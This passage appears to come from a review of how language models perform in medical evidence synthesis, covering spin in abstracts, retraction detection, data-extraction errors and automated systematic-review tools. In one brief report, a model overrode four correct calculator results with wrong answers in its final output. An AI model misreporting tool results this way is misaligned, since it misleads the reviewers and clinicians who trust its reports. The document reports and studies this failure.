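The paired abstracts differ in content as well as tone, so a careful reader might reasonably be a little more hopeful after reading the versions with spin. The rewritten breast cancer abstract reports that slightly more patients died with treatment A (35.4% against 33.5%), which the published one leaves out. Another pair concerns an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The version with spin highlights a favourable result in women with mildly abnormal smears, while the rewritten version gives the result for all the women, which was not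 significant. But the human experts read the same pairs, so these differences can't explain why the models' ratings shifted almost five times as much. People may avoid high and low scores more than models do, which could explain part of that gap.

When Yun and colleagues asked models whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet even the models that detected spin well gave higher ratings to the abstracts that contained it. As in Zyskind's experiment, the models could make the right judgement when asked for it but didn't apply it when answering a different question.

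Spin also passed into plain-language summaries. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts at an American fifth-grade reading level (about age ten). Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the original abstract had contained spin, similar to the shifts for the abstracts. The size of the shift depended more on which model rated the treatment than on which model wrote the summary. No patients or other human readers took part. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries made the spin worse or only preserved it.

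### Prompts that reduce the effect of spin

Yun and colleagues tried three remedies. They told the model whether the abstract contained spin, gave it its own earlier answer to that question, or had it look for spin and then rate the treatment in a single prompt. They also built a larger set of 150 pairs from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin.

| Prompt | Shift in rating, 30 cancer pairs | Shift in rating, 150 other pairs |
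|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Rate it, given the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin, then rate | 1.14 | Smaller improvement than in the cancer pairs |
| Human experts, no special instructions | 0.71 | – |

An instruction to look for spin first is easy to add to a prompt and worked best on the cancer trials. It helped less on the larger set, and giving a model its own earlier label didn't help at all, perhaps because models were worse at detecting spin in that set (60% correct). The smaller shifts in that set may mean that GPT-4o removed less of the spin than human editors would have.

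A smaller shift doesn't necessarily mean a better rating. For the colposcopy trial, GPT-4o Mini originally gave 7 to the version with spin and 3 to the version without. Prompting it to look for spin first lowered these ratings to 4 and 2. Lower ratings suit a treatment whose main result was not significant, but the cancer set contained only such trials, so a prompt that made a model doubt every treatment would have looked equally successful. The prompt still needs to be tested on treatments that clearly work, to see whether it lowers their ratings too.

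### When the supplied evidence is false

MedMeta, the benchmark by Ha and colleagues, includes a more extreme test of whether models repeat their source material uncritically. A model writes the conclusion of a published meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies. The benchmark covers 81 meta-analyses, with a median of 11 abstracts each. Three judge models compare the result with the published conclusion and score it from 0 to 5. One of the judges, O4 Mini, was also among the models tested. A score of 3 means the main findings match but details are missing, 1 means the conclusion is substantially different, and 0 means it contradicts the original.

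| Model | Title only | Correct abstracts | Abstracts found by search | Negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 2.10 | 3.16 | 3.17 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 2.00 | 2.79 | 2.94 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.72 | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.72 | 2.63 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 2.58 | 2.31 | 0.98 |

Gemini Flash 2.5 got the best score, 3.17, working with abstracts it had retrieved from a collection of 25,000. It may have had an advantage, because Ha and colleagues had used it to select meta-analyses whose conclusions seemed possible to infer from the abstracts, which cut the candidates from 1,463 to 187 before the final sampling. The scoring looks reasonable on average, since the model judges' scores correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with those of nine human annotators, who were pharmacists, biologists and holders of a master's degree in biohealth, with about two years'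 experience. For a single conclusion, however, the model and human scores could differ by well over a point.

For the last column, Ha and colleagues had a language model reverse the findings in every abstract while keeping them medically plausible. Scores fell to about 1, lower than when the models had only a title and relied on their training. They call this a universal vulnerability.

The MedMeta prompt, however, told the models to base the conclusion strictly on the abstracts, without outside knowledge. A model that followed these instructions would have reported the false findings accurately and scored close to 0. For example, if someone altered the three Asian cord-care trials so that more babies died with chlorhexidine, "These trials found higher mortality with chlorhexidine" would summarise the documents faithfully, but the MedMeta score would reflect only that the claim about chlorhexidine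 is false. A refusal to write a conclusion would probably also have scored badly, because it wouldn't resemble the published one.

The result is still a warning for anyone building a tool that answers only from retrieved documents, because the tool will repeat the errors in those documents. But a model that overrode its sources whenever they conflicted with its training would also be dangerous. For example, a model trained only on evidence from before 2017 might have rejected the findings of that year's trials of closing a patent foramen ovale as errors.

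The most useful response would report what the documents state and add that it conflicts with other evidence. A test of this would let the model use outside knowledge and would score the accuracy of the report and the warning separately. It should also falsify one abstract in ten rather than all, because a reviewer is more likely to find one bad trial among several good ones.

### Retracted articles

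Retracted trials are a real example of false or unreliable evidence that remains in circulation. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%. When the models did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong, even if detailed.

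The models very rarely claimed that an article had been retracted when it had not. Among 34,070 unretracted articles, they did so 28 times when working from titles and abstracts, and 55 times from full texts. It is therefore worth following up when a model says an article has been retracted, but readers can take almost no reassurance from being told that an article is sound.

The models worked offline, so they had to rely on memory, and the articles came from many fields besides medicine. A program can look up whether an article has been retracted, so this problem is easier to fix than weak judgement about evidence. Thelwall's test was also easier than ordinary use in one respect, because he asked about retraction directly. People who request a summary of the trials on a treatment seldom mention retraction, so the models would have to check for it without being asked.

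### Randomised trials of plain-language summaries

Every Cochrane review comes with a plain-language summary for readers without medical training. These summaries are a favourable case for language models because the source is already a careful review that states the certainty of its evidence. At least two teams have run randomised comparisons of AI and human versions.

Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three summaries drafted by ChatGPT and checked by people, or the three published, human-written summaries of the same reviews. Readers then answered ten comprehension questions. The average scores were 88.9% with the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% with the human-written ones, a difference of 0.03 percentage points (95% CI from 1.9 in one direction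 to 2.0 in the other). The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of less than 10 points would count as "no worse", and the result was well within that limit. Readers trusted both kinds about equally and were poor at telling which was which.

This trial measured how well people understood a summary, not whether the summary was right. Human checkers corrected numerical errors in ChatGPT's drafts before any participant saw the text, so the trial supports using a model together with a human checker. It doesn't estimate how often the uncorrected drafts would have misled someone, and it covers only three reviews.

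Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, had ChatGPT-4o summarise 18 reviews from their abstracts and did not correct its errors. They used a long prompt, which they had refined after earlier versions led the model to invent or omit content. Two laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group assessed each summary without knowing who had written it. The assessors would have submitted ChatGPT's version for publication in 64% of assessments and the human version in 36%.

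The editorial group members also used a ten-point checklist based on Cochrane's guidance. ChatGPT's summaries gave a sufficient account of the results in 94% of assessments, compared with 61% for the human ones. For the limitations of the evidence, the figures were 64% and 36%. Both are low, and this is the checklist item most closely related to the use of "probably" and "may" to convey certainty. The checklist did not cover whether the statements in the summary agreed with the review. The two editorial assessors also co-authored the study, but they correctly identified few of ChatGPT's texts, so the blinding should have limited any bias.

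*The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries*, a smaller study without randomisation, did check whether summaries reported results accurately. Of ten generated summaries, three did, four had minor errors, and three had major errors because they gave the wrong total number of participants.

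## Numerical errors from trial report to pooled estimate

Numerical drift is a change in a number, or in what it refers to, between the trial report and the sentence a clinician reads. A reviewer or program chooses a result from the paper, reads it, often converts it into another form, pools it with results from other trials and describes the pooled estimate in words. Each step can introduce an error, and the wrong number usually looks as plausible as the right one.

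### Choosing a result

A trial report may contain several results for what sounds like a single outcome. SELECT2 tested thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a catheter, in people with large strokes. Its report gives deaths at two time points:

| Deaths | Thrombectomy plus medical therapy | Medical therapy alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 42 of 178 (23.6%) | 44 of 174 (25.3%) | 0.93 |
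| Within 90 days | 68 of 177 (38.4%) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) | 0.93 |

*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked several AI systems for the number of deaths within 90 days in a thrombectomy trial. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, gave in-hospital deaths instead. Both sets of figures give the same risk ratio to two decimal places, so comparing ratios would not reveal the error. But the in-hospital figures leave out 53 deaths, which makes the ratio less precise and would give the trial about half its proper weight in a fixed-effect meta-analysis. A doctor who used them to tell a patient the chance of dying within 90 days of thrombectomy would say 24% instead of 38%.

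A program can also pick the wrong analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who received the treatment as planned. Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to surgery and 100 to drugs, and 20 die in each group. The risk ratio is 1. If ten of the deaths in the surgery group happened before the operation, a per-protocol analysis would count only ten deaths among the 90 people who had surgery. The risk ratio would then be 0.56, even though the operation prevented no deaths. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, list confusion between these two analyses among the known failures of their automated reviewing system. The system also sometimes extracts data from the wrong table or mistakes another outcome for the trial's main one.

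### Reading and copying it

A model can extract the right numbers but assign them to the wrong treatment groups. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract survival times from IPSOS, a trial comparing the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab with chemotherapy in lung cancer. In one subgroup, median survival was 8.4 months in one arm and 10.2 months in the other. The model swapped the two numbers, which made the wrong treatment appear better.

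An error like this can reverse a pooled result. In *LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026), a model that read each paper once produced a pooled odds ratio of 0.88, instead of the correct 2.15, for a biliary outcome in a comparison of keyhole with open gallbladder surgery. Swapping the arms in every trial would have given 0.47 (1/2.15), so the mistake probably affected only some of the trials.

A program can also report the wrong count. In another stroke trial, RESCUE-Japan LIMIT, 36 patients in the thrombectomy group had died or needed constant care at 90 days. Xie and colleagues found that *meta-pipe* had reported 58. This error multiplies the trial's risk ratio by 1.6, which would make a treatment that prevents a fifth of bad outcomes appear to increase them by 29%.

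### Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation

For outcomes such as pain or blood pressure, tr reports give each group's average with either the standard deviation (SD) or the standard error (SE). The SD measures how much patients vary, and the SE measures how precise the average is. Either can follow a "±" sign in a table. The SE equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of patients, so with 100 patients it is a tenth of the SD.

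Suppose two trials each have 100 patients per arm and an SD of 10. Trial A finds a difference of 2 points between groups, and Trial B finds a difference of 0. The SE of each difference is √(10²/100 + 10²/100), or 1.41, so the trials have equal weight. The pooled difference is 1.0 (95% CI −1.0 to 3.0), so there is no clear effect.

Now suppose Trial A's paper reports an SE of 1 for each group, and a reviewer or a model enters it as the SD. The SE of the difference becomes √(1²/100 + 1²/100), or 0.14, and the trial's weight increases a hundredfold:

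| | Correct entry | SE entered as SD |
|---|---|---|
| Trial A: difference, share of weight | 2, 50% | 2, 99% |
| Trial B: difference, share of weight | 0, 50% | 0, 1% |
| Pooled difference (95% CI) | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | 1.98 (1.70 to 2.26) |

The pooled result now shows a highly significant benefit that the trials did not find, and the number that caused this error appears in the paper. A random-effects model would hide part of the error by treating the apparent conflict between the trials as real variation, giving a pooled estimate of 1.5 (−0.2 to 3.2).

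When reviewers pool standardised mean differences (SMDs), the mistake also inflates the effect size, because an SMD is the mean difference divided by the SD. Trial A's SMD would be 2.0 instead of 0.2, and the pooled SMD would rise from 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30) to 0.80 (0.59 to 1.01).

People also mistake standard errors for standard deviations. Kadlec and colleagues, in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found a strength-training meta-analysis that reported an effect on squats of 14.1 standard deviations instead of 3.1. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, found the same error in nine of the 16 effects in a highly cited meta-analysis of recreational football and aerobic fitness. Correcting it reduced the pooled standardized mean difference from 1.46 to 0.54. All nine trial reports had clearly labelled the values as standard errors. Only three of the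 nine wrong effects were large enough to look suspicious, so a search for outliers would have missed the other six.

*Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025), a tutorial for reviewers, recommends checking the trial with the most weight against its original report. This check leads to Trial A in the first version of the example, but to Trial B in the SMD version, because Trial A has only 40% of the weight there. The tutorial also suggests looking for SDs much larger or smaller than those in the other trials, which works in both versions and is easy to automate.

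### Counting a trial twice

Sandercock also re-examined six comparisons of football with running. After he corrected the standard errors, football still had a small, significant advantage, with an SMD of 0.29 (0.07 to 0.50). He then noticed two pairs of studies with nearly identical data, including running groups with exactly the same fitness values. Each pair probably described the same people. When he left out the suspected duplicates, the SMD fell to 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.49) and was no longer significant.

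If a model entered two articles about Trial A as separate trials, the correct pooled difference of 1.0 would become 1.33 (−0.27 to 2.93), which is too large and falsely precise. Software that removes duplicate articles may not prevent this, because two reports of one trial can have different titles and authors. In Sandercock's pairs, even the number of football players differed by one. Counting one control group twice, as in the cord-care example, causes a similar problem.

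### Putting the result into words

An abstract can misreport a correct calculation. Sandercock's abstract implies that football's advantage over running lost significance because he corrected the standard errors, but according to his results section, it lost significance only when he removed the suspected duplicates. The abstract also gives the upper limit of the original confidence interval as 1.4, while the results section gives 1.3. A model that summarised only the abstract would repeat both errors.

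A language model can get the right answer from a tool and still report a wrong one. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, a model used a calculator eight times to judge whether evidence was too imprecise. The calculator gave the right answer every time, but the model replaced four of the answers with wrong ones in its final output. For readmissions after stroke, it changed the imprecision from "serious" to "not serious" because the confidence interval excluded the value for no effect. It did not apply the second criterion, which was whether the trials contained enough patients. Eight calls are too few to estimate how often this happens.

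### How accurately models extract numbers

*Automatically Extracting Numerical Results from Randomized Controlled Trials with Large Language Models* (Yun, Pogrebitskiy and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the first large tests. The team gave GPT-4 and several smaller models the abstracts and results sections of 110 trial reports and asked for 656 results. A yes-or-no outcome such as death requires four numbers, the events and the group size in each of the two arms. A measured outcome requires six, the average, SD and group size in each arm.

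| Type of outcome | Each number correct (GPT-4) | All numbers correct (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, four numbers | 74% to 84% | 65.5% |
| Measured, six numbers | 69% to 75% | 48.7% |

Models have improved greatly since then, but the types of error are still relevant. The earlier models often took numbers from the wrong arm, outcome or time point, and occasionally confused standard errors with standard deviations. They also often answered "unknown" when the correct value was negative, possibly because the text showed the minus sign as two hyphens.

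In the scores for single numbers, "unknown" counted as correct if a paper didn't report the value. BioMistral, a small medical model, scored 47% on the treatment groups' standard deviations, even though it never extracted enough data to calculate a single effect.

Yun and colleagues also had GPT-4 repeat a Cochrane meta-analysis of remdesivir for COVID-19. It got all four numbers right for only two of the four trials, yet the pooled odds ratio was almost unchanged at 0.92 (0.80 to 1.07). One large trial had 78% or 79% of the weight, depending on the model, and the trial with the most obvious error had about 1%. For that trial, GPT-4 entered five deaths among 396 patients, which the researchers call a hallucination. But GPT-4 probably merged the trial's five-day and ten-day remdesivir groups, which had 396 patients in total. Merging them can be a legitimate choice.

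Agreement on a pooled estimate is therefore weak evidence that the data behind it are right, and this is also true of human reviews. Mathes and colleagues describe three reviews of the same eight trials. In these reviews, 8% to 42% of the extracted data were wrong, but the pooled risk ratios differed by only 0.01 to 0.05.

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 36 studies used for a Japanese sepsis guideline. The team ran the models in May and June 2024, so the paper does not cover recent ones.

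| Model | Study descriptions without error | Outcome data without error | Same outcome data in repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% | 65.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% | 56.9% |

The gap between descriptions and outcomes is partly due to scoring. A description counted as free of error if about 80% of it was right, whereas outcome numbers had to be exact. Most outcome errors were missing values, and at most 10% were invented values. Asking the models to work step by step made little difference. Asking them to review their own answers raised Gemini's accuracy on outcomes to 63.0% but had little effect on the other models.

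*What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested three somewhat newer models and also found that omissions were the main problem. The data the models extracted was mostly correct (high precision), but they missed too much of the required data (poor recall). Prompts tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15%. A missing value does less harm than a wrong one if someone notices the gap and fills it, but otherwise the trial drops out of the meta-analysis.

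Repeated extraction can help find errors. Ren and colleagues had three models extract cancer trial results together, correct them over three rounds and label each result by how consistent it was between rounds. They counted a result as correct only if the estimate and both confidence limits matched the paper, and 690 of 804 results (85.8%) met this standard. But 71 of the 114 errors were labelled "high confidence", because a model can misread a table the same way every time. Accuracy reached about 97% after people also checked results from blurry figures and from trials with several published versions.

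### AutoForest

A forest plot is a chart that shows each trial's result and the pooled estimate. *AutoForest* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that produces one from a set of papers. The user uploads the papers and names the treatment, comparison and outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracts the numbers and explains where each came from. The user can correct the numbers, and a standard statistics package pools them.

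The researchers tested it on 32 forest plots from 18 Cochrane reviews. Four clinical experts and four graduate students made plots by hand and with AutoForest:

| | By hand | AutoForest alone | AutoForest with the user's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: numbers correct | 45.8% | 82.5% | 90.2% |
| Students: numbers correct | 36.9% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Experts: minutes per plot | 70.4 | – | 29.8 |
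| Students: minutes per plot | 53.8 | – | 26.5 |

The time saved is impressive, but the manual scores are too low to represent normal human accuracy. Buscemi and colleagues found errors in only 17.7% of items when one person extracted the data and another checked them. The participants here worked alone, and they scored well only if they made the same choices as Cochrane's reviewers, which even careful people often fail to do. AutoForest was scored against the same reviews and did much better, though Claude may have seen some of them during training.

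In one example, an expert working by hand got three of eight numbers right. The expert failed to find one study's data and used the wrong results section for another. AutoForest got six right (75%), but its plot was still wrong.

Most of AutoForest's errors probably came from choosing the wrong result. The software that converted the papers to text got 97.8% of the numbers in tables right, so misread tables can't explain an error rate of about 17%. When the user doesn't specify a time point, the model is prompted to use the latest one, which won't suit every review. AutoForest doesn't highlight the source passage, so the user has to look for it. Experts changed 10.4% of the numbers and students only 2.8%, which suggests finding the remaining errors takes expertise. The test didn't cover trials with several arms, such as those of cord care in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

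### High accuracy per number, few error-free meta-analyses

A meta-analysis of ten trials with a yes-or-no outcome needs 40 numbers. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%.

| Accuracy per number | Error-free with 5 trials | Error-free with 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 12% | 1% |

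At the 93.1% that Huang and Lin quote for otto-SR, the figure for ten trials would be 6%.

These figures are too pessimistic because real errors are not independent. A model that looks at the wrong time point tends to get several numbers in the same result wrong, which leaves more of the other results correct. If GPT-4's errors in Yun and colleagues' test had been independent, it would have got all four numbers right for 39% of yes-or-no outcomes, but it did so for 65.5%. The share of complete results that are correct is therefore a better starting point. If that share is 87%, about half of five-trial meta-analyses and a quarter of ten-trial ones would be free of errors.

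An error matters to a clinician only if it changes the conclusion, and there is much less evidence on how often that happens. Huang and Lin's system, LUMEN, uses one model to extract data in three passes and a second to settle disagreements. Its pooled estimates agreed in direction with published meta-analyses for all 13 outcomes that Huang and Lin could compare. With so few outcomes, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 75%, and an estimate can have the right direction but be far too large. LUMEN also produced 34 analyses that could be pooled, compared with six for a single pass by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The single-pass version kept each paper's exact wording for an outcome, so the program didn't group results from different trials that had measured the same thing.

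### MetaRigor

MetaRigor, which Xie and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed to preserve the meaning of each number as it passes from one step to the next. It identifies each result by study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis. For SELECT2, it therefore has separate entries for deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days, and it can leave either one empty.

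It works as follows:

1. The system groups the articles, supplements and registry records that belong to the same trial.
2. A language model lists the results in these documents, with the group, time point and other details of each.
3. The model decides whether a result matches the one the review needs. Written rules, called a task contract, specify what evidence it may use and forbid it to borrow numbers from other time points or populations. If the evidence is unclear, the model has to answer "unresolved".
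4. A program checks that every number has a link to a real passage in a permitted document, and rejects the whole result if any link fails.
5. Programs calculate and pool the effects. They also apply fixed rules to the model's judgements about risk of bias and certainty, and the model then writes the report from the stored results.

The researchers tested extraction on ten reviews with 195 reported results containing 828 numbers. Two people prepared the answer key independently and agreed on 98.6% of the numbers before discussing the rest. Each result had four or six numbers and counted as correct only if all of them were right. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

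| System | Complete results delivered | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 199 | 170 | 85.4% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| Codex CLI | 195 | 165 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| *meta-pipe* | 103 | 79 | 76.7% | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Manalyzer | 64 | 63 | 98.4% | 32.3% | 48.6% |

All four systems used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. MetaRigor did best, but it got only five more results right than Codex CLI, a general-purpose coding agent. Manalyzer, another automated reviewing system, left out two-thirds of the results but was almost always right on those it included.

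Switching models changed the scores by more than this small lead. With GPT-6.1 Terra, MetaRigor returned 144 complete results, of which 134 were correct. Its precision rose to 93.1%, while its recall fell to 68.7% and its F1 to 79.1%. Codex CLI also became more selective, with 120 of 126 results correct. A team that plans to fill in missing results by hand might prefer GPT-6.1 Terra despite the lower F1, because the team would have 10 wrong results to find instead of 29.

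Xie and colleagues also tested MetaRigor with parts removed. Without the task contracts, it got 162 results right instead of 170, and F1 fell to 81.6%. They didn't test extraction without the programmed rules. In the risk-of-bias stage, when the model applied some of those rules itself, the number of correct overall judgements fell from 20 of 32 to six. This supports letting programs apply fixed rules, but it doesn't measure how much doing so helps with arithmetic.

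### What a source link cannot guarantee

Of the 199 results with valid source links, 29 were still wrong. The link check had removed 10 of the 209 complete results, six wrong and four correct, and F1 barely changed (86.1% to 86.3%).

The program confirms only that the linked passage exists and comes from a permitted document. It doesn't check that the passage supports the number or that the number is the right one for the review's question. The in-hospital deaths from SELECT2 would pass if the link led to the table that reports them. Checking the link also won't uncover a more suitable result elsewhere in the paper or a trial that the system missed. A person can check a number faster with a link, but needs to compare the outcome, group and time point as well as the digits.

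A system can find the right passage and still make the wrong judgement. When Xie and colleagues removed the programmed rules from the certainty stage, the system found more of the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant (90.8% against 83.0%), but its judgements matched theirs less often (68.8% against 80.2%).

### Seven reviews from extraction to report

In the last experiment, four systems worked through seven reviews, with each stage using the output of the one before. Xie and colleagues call this an end-to-end test, but they supplied the trials, so it didn't include searching or screening. The answer key contained 2,133 facts. MetaRigor produced 1,864, of which 1,539 were correct. Its F1 was 77.0%, compared with 67.2% for Codex CLI, 51.8% for OpenHands and 48.3% for *meta-pipe*.

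| Stage | MetaRigor F1 | Codex CLI F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 86.9% | 85.8% |
| Risk of bias | 63.7% | 56.5% |
| Certainty of evidence | 64.0% | 40.2% |
| Written report | 92.4% | 47.7% |

MetaRigor's advantage came almost entirely from the later stages. Its written reports were much more accurate than Codex CLI's, although the two systems extracted the numbers about equally well.

The researchers traced some errors through to the final reports. The in-hospital deaths that OpenHands took from SELECT2 appeared in a table of deaths within 90 days. The risk-of-bias stage rated this result "high risk", the same rating MetaRigor gave the correct one, so the rating didn't reveal the error. *meta-pipe* used the wrong count of 58 from RESCUE-Japan LIMIT in its statistical calculations and in the material for its report. Codex CLI found the number of patients with little or no disability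 after 90 days for only one of six trials, so it couldn't pool results or rate the certainty of the evidence.

The F1 of 77.0% gives a wrong group size the same weight as a wrong count that reverses a treatment effect, so it doesn't measure how many of the seven reviews reached the right conclusion. The paper has no separate figure for pooled estimates. Researchers could check the conclusions by recalculating each meta-analysis with the correct data and counting how many change, as Xu and colleagues did for human-written reviews.

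## Automated reviews compared with human teams: otto-SR and the CESAR study

MetaRigor's seven test reviews came with their trials already chosen. In a real review, reviewers have to find the trials among thousands of search results, and a missing trial can change a conclusion as much as a wrong number. The automated reviewing system otto-SR starts from the search results, and its developers have compared it directly with human reviewers.

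### How otto-SR works and what its developers tested

Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested the system on screening, data extraction and risk of bias. They released the first version of the paper in June 2025 and have since revised it. According to the project's website, otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a different language model handles each stage:

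1. A person uploads the search results, and Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the articles from PDF into structured text.
2. GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and the full texts to decide which studies qualify.
3. o3-mini-high extracts the data from the studies that remain.

Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the scores probably understate what such a system could do in late 2026.

In screening, sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible studies that it rejects. Reviewers care more about sensitivity because an eligible study rejected at this stage never reaches the meta-analysis, while they can still remove an ineligible one later.

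| Task | Material | Reference answer | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | Original reviewers' decisions after reading full texts | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | Original data after blinded adjudication | 93.1% correct | 79.7% correct |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Original judgements after blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.74 to 0.98 | – |
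| Redoing whole reviews | 146,276 records from 12 Cochrane reviews | Original analyses | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies |

If a search returned 10,000 records and 50 were eligible, otto-SR would find 48 of the eligible records and the human screeners would find 41. Each would also accept about 200 ineligible records.

### Whether the results were "superhuman"

The first version of the paper concluded that language models can "autonomously conduct" reviews with "superhuman performance". It compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers who screened studies for reviews that others had written, and it scored both against the original reviewers' decisions. otto-SR matched those decisions more closely than the graduate-level researchers did, but the original reviewers would have scored 100% by definition.

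The second team may have missed some studies through carelessness, but it may also have read the inclusion criteria differently or lacked information that the original reviewers had. Such missing information misled Hamilton and colleagues' replicators, and here it would have counted as human error.

The extraction result is stronger, because the developers had the original reviewers' data adjudicated before using it as the answer key. The human extractors were wrong on 20.3% of data points, slightly more than the 17.7% in Buscemi and colleagues' study, so they were not unusually poor. But *meta-pipe* points out that otto-SR's developers relied on a language model for grading and reported no costs. If that grader accepted a model's phrasing more readily than a person's terse notes, it would have widened the gap between otto-SR and the human extractors. The same paper credits otto-SR with a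 standard of validation that *meta-pipe* has not reached.

The revised abstract is more modest. It drops the words "superhuman" and "autonomously", along with the claim that otto-SR redid the twelve Cochrane reviews in two days, the equivalent of 12 work-years. The original described a system that supports and automates everything "from initial search to analysis", while the revision describes one that automates three of the most laborious tasks. An intermediate conference version, *AUTOMATION OF SYSTEMATIC REVIEWS WITH LARGE LANGUAGE MODELS* (Cao), lists only two, because the developers had not yet added risk-of-bias assessment. The revision also states that two people reviewed every discrepancy in the Cochrane test and verified the system's output before the final meta-analyses.

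Comparing two days with 12 work-years is unfair. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) notes that the 12-work-year figure assumes one year per review. A review may take a year to finish without occupying anyone full-time. The original authors had also already framed the questions and set the inclusion criteria, so the two days left out some of the hardest intellectual work. They probably didn't include the human checking either.

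That checking could be a lot of work. If otto-SR was as specific on the Cochrane reviews as in the screening test, it wrongly kept about 3,100 of the 146,276 records, or roughly 250 per review, and people had to separate these from the 114 eligible studies. The true number may be much smaller, since some of the apparent false inclusions in the screening test could have been eligible studies that the original reviewers missed. Reading 250 articles is still far less work than screening the average of 12,000 records per review.

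People also remained responsible for rating the certainty of the evidence and writing the conclusion after the meta-analysis. The study therefore provides evidence on whether the right trials and numbers reach the analysis, but not on whether a model would have written "reduces" where Cochrane wrote "may reduce".

### What changed in the twelve Cochrane reviews

otto-SR found 78% more eligible studies than the original authors had included. The gain was uneven. It averages about four extra studies per review, but the first version of the paper gives a median of two, so a few reviews account for much of it. Some of the extra studies may also be newer than the reviews, because otto-SR updated them as well as repeating them. Finding a trial published after the original search doesn't show that the original authors overlooked anything.

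The system rarely excluded a study that belonged in a review. The median number of wrongly excluded studies per review was 0, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the reviews) of 0 to 0.25. For twelve reviews, these figures are consistent with nine having no wrongly excluded studies and three having at least one.

With the new data, two of the twelve reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. That is a quarter of the reviews, but with so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 53%. Cao and colleagues give these counts in the abstract without naming the reviews or the outcomes. The reason for each change matters more than the count because, as with the cord-care reviews, a result can gain or lose significance through new trials, a different choice among valid results or a wrong number, and only a wrong number is an error in the data.

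The two human checkers make an error by otto-SR less likely, but they also mean that people and software produced the three changed results together. These results therefore don't show how many would have changed without the checkers, which matters to anyone who wants to run such a system unattended.

Outsiders have had little chance to test otto-SR. The medical librarian who wrote *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki guide for health librarians, had spoken to the developers and offered suggestions, but had no access to the system in July 2025 and so could not assess it. The developers said they would share a trial version when one was available. The page still describes the tool as unreleased in 2026. It also raises a broader concern that language models give answers without showing how they searched for sources.

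### AutoSynthesis and the trouble with a close average

*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) also automated the search, which otto-SR did not. A user types a research question, and a series of agents writes the review protocol, searches five databases, reads the articles, extracts the statistics and pools them. Another agent checks each extracted value against the article and deletes any it can't find. Ordinary statistical code does the calculations.

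The main test used a non-medical question, whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages, most of them written by humans. The reference answer came from a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues with 17,422 participants. AutoSynthesis and the meta-analysis both used Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference (SMD) corrected for small samples. AutoSynthesis got 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226), while Hölbling and colleagues had got 0.020.

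Taherinezhad and colleagues describe these results as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that earlier researchers used for reanalyses. That tolerance is very wide here, because it exceeds the whole effect of some common treatments. An estimate of zero would have been closer to the experts' result than AutoSynthesis's estimate was.

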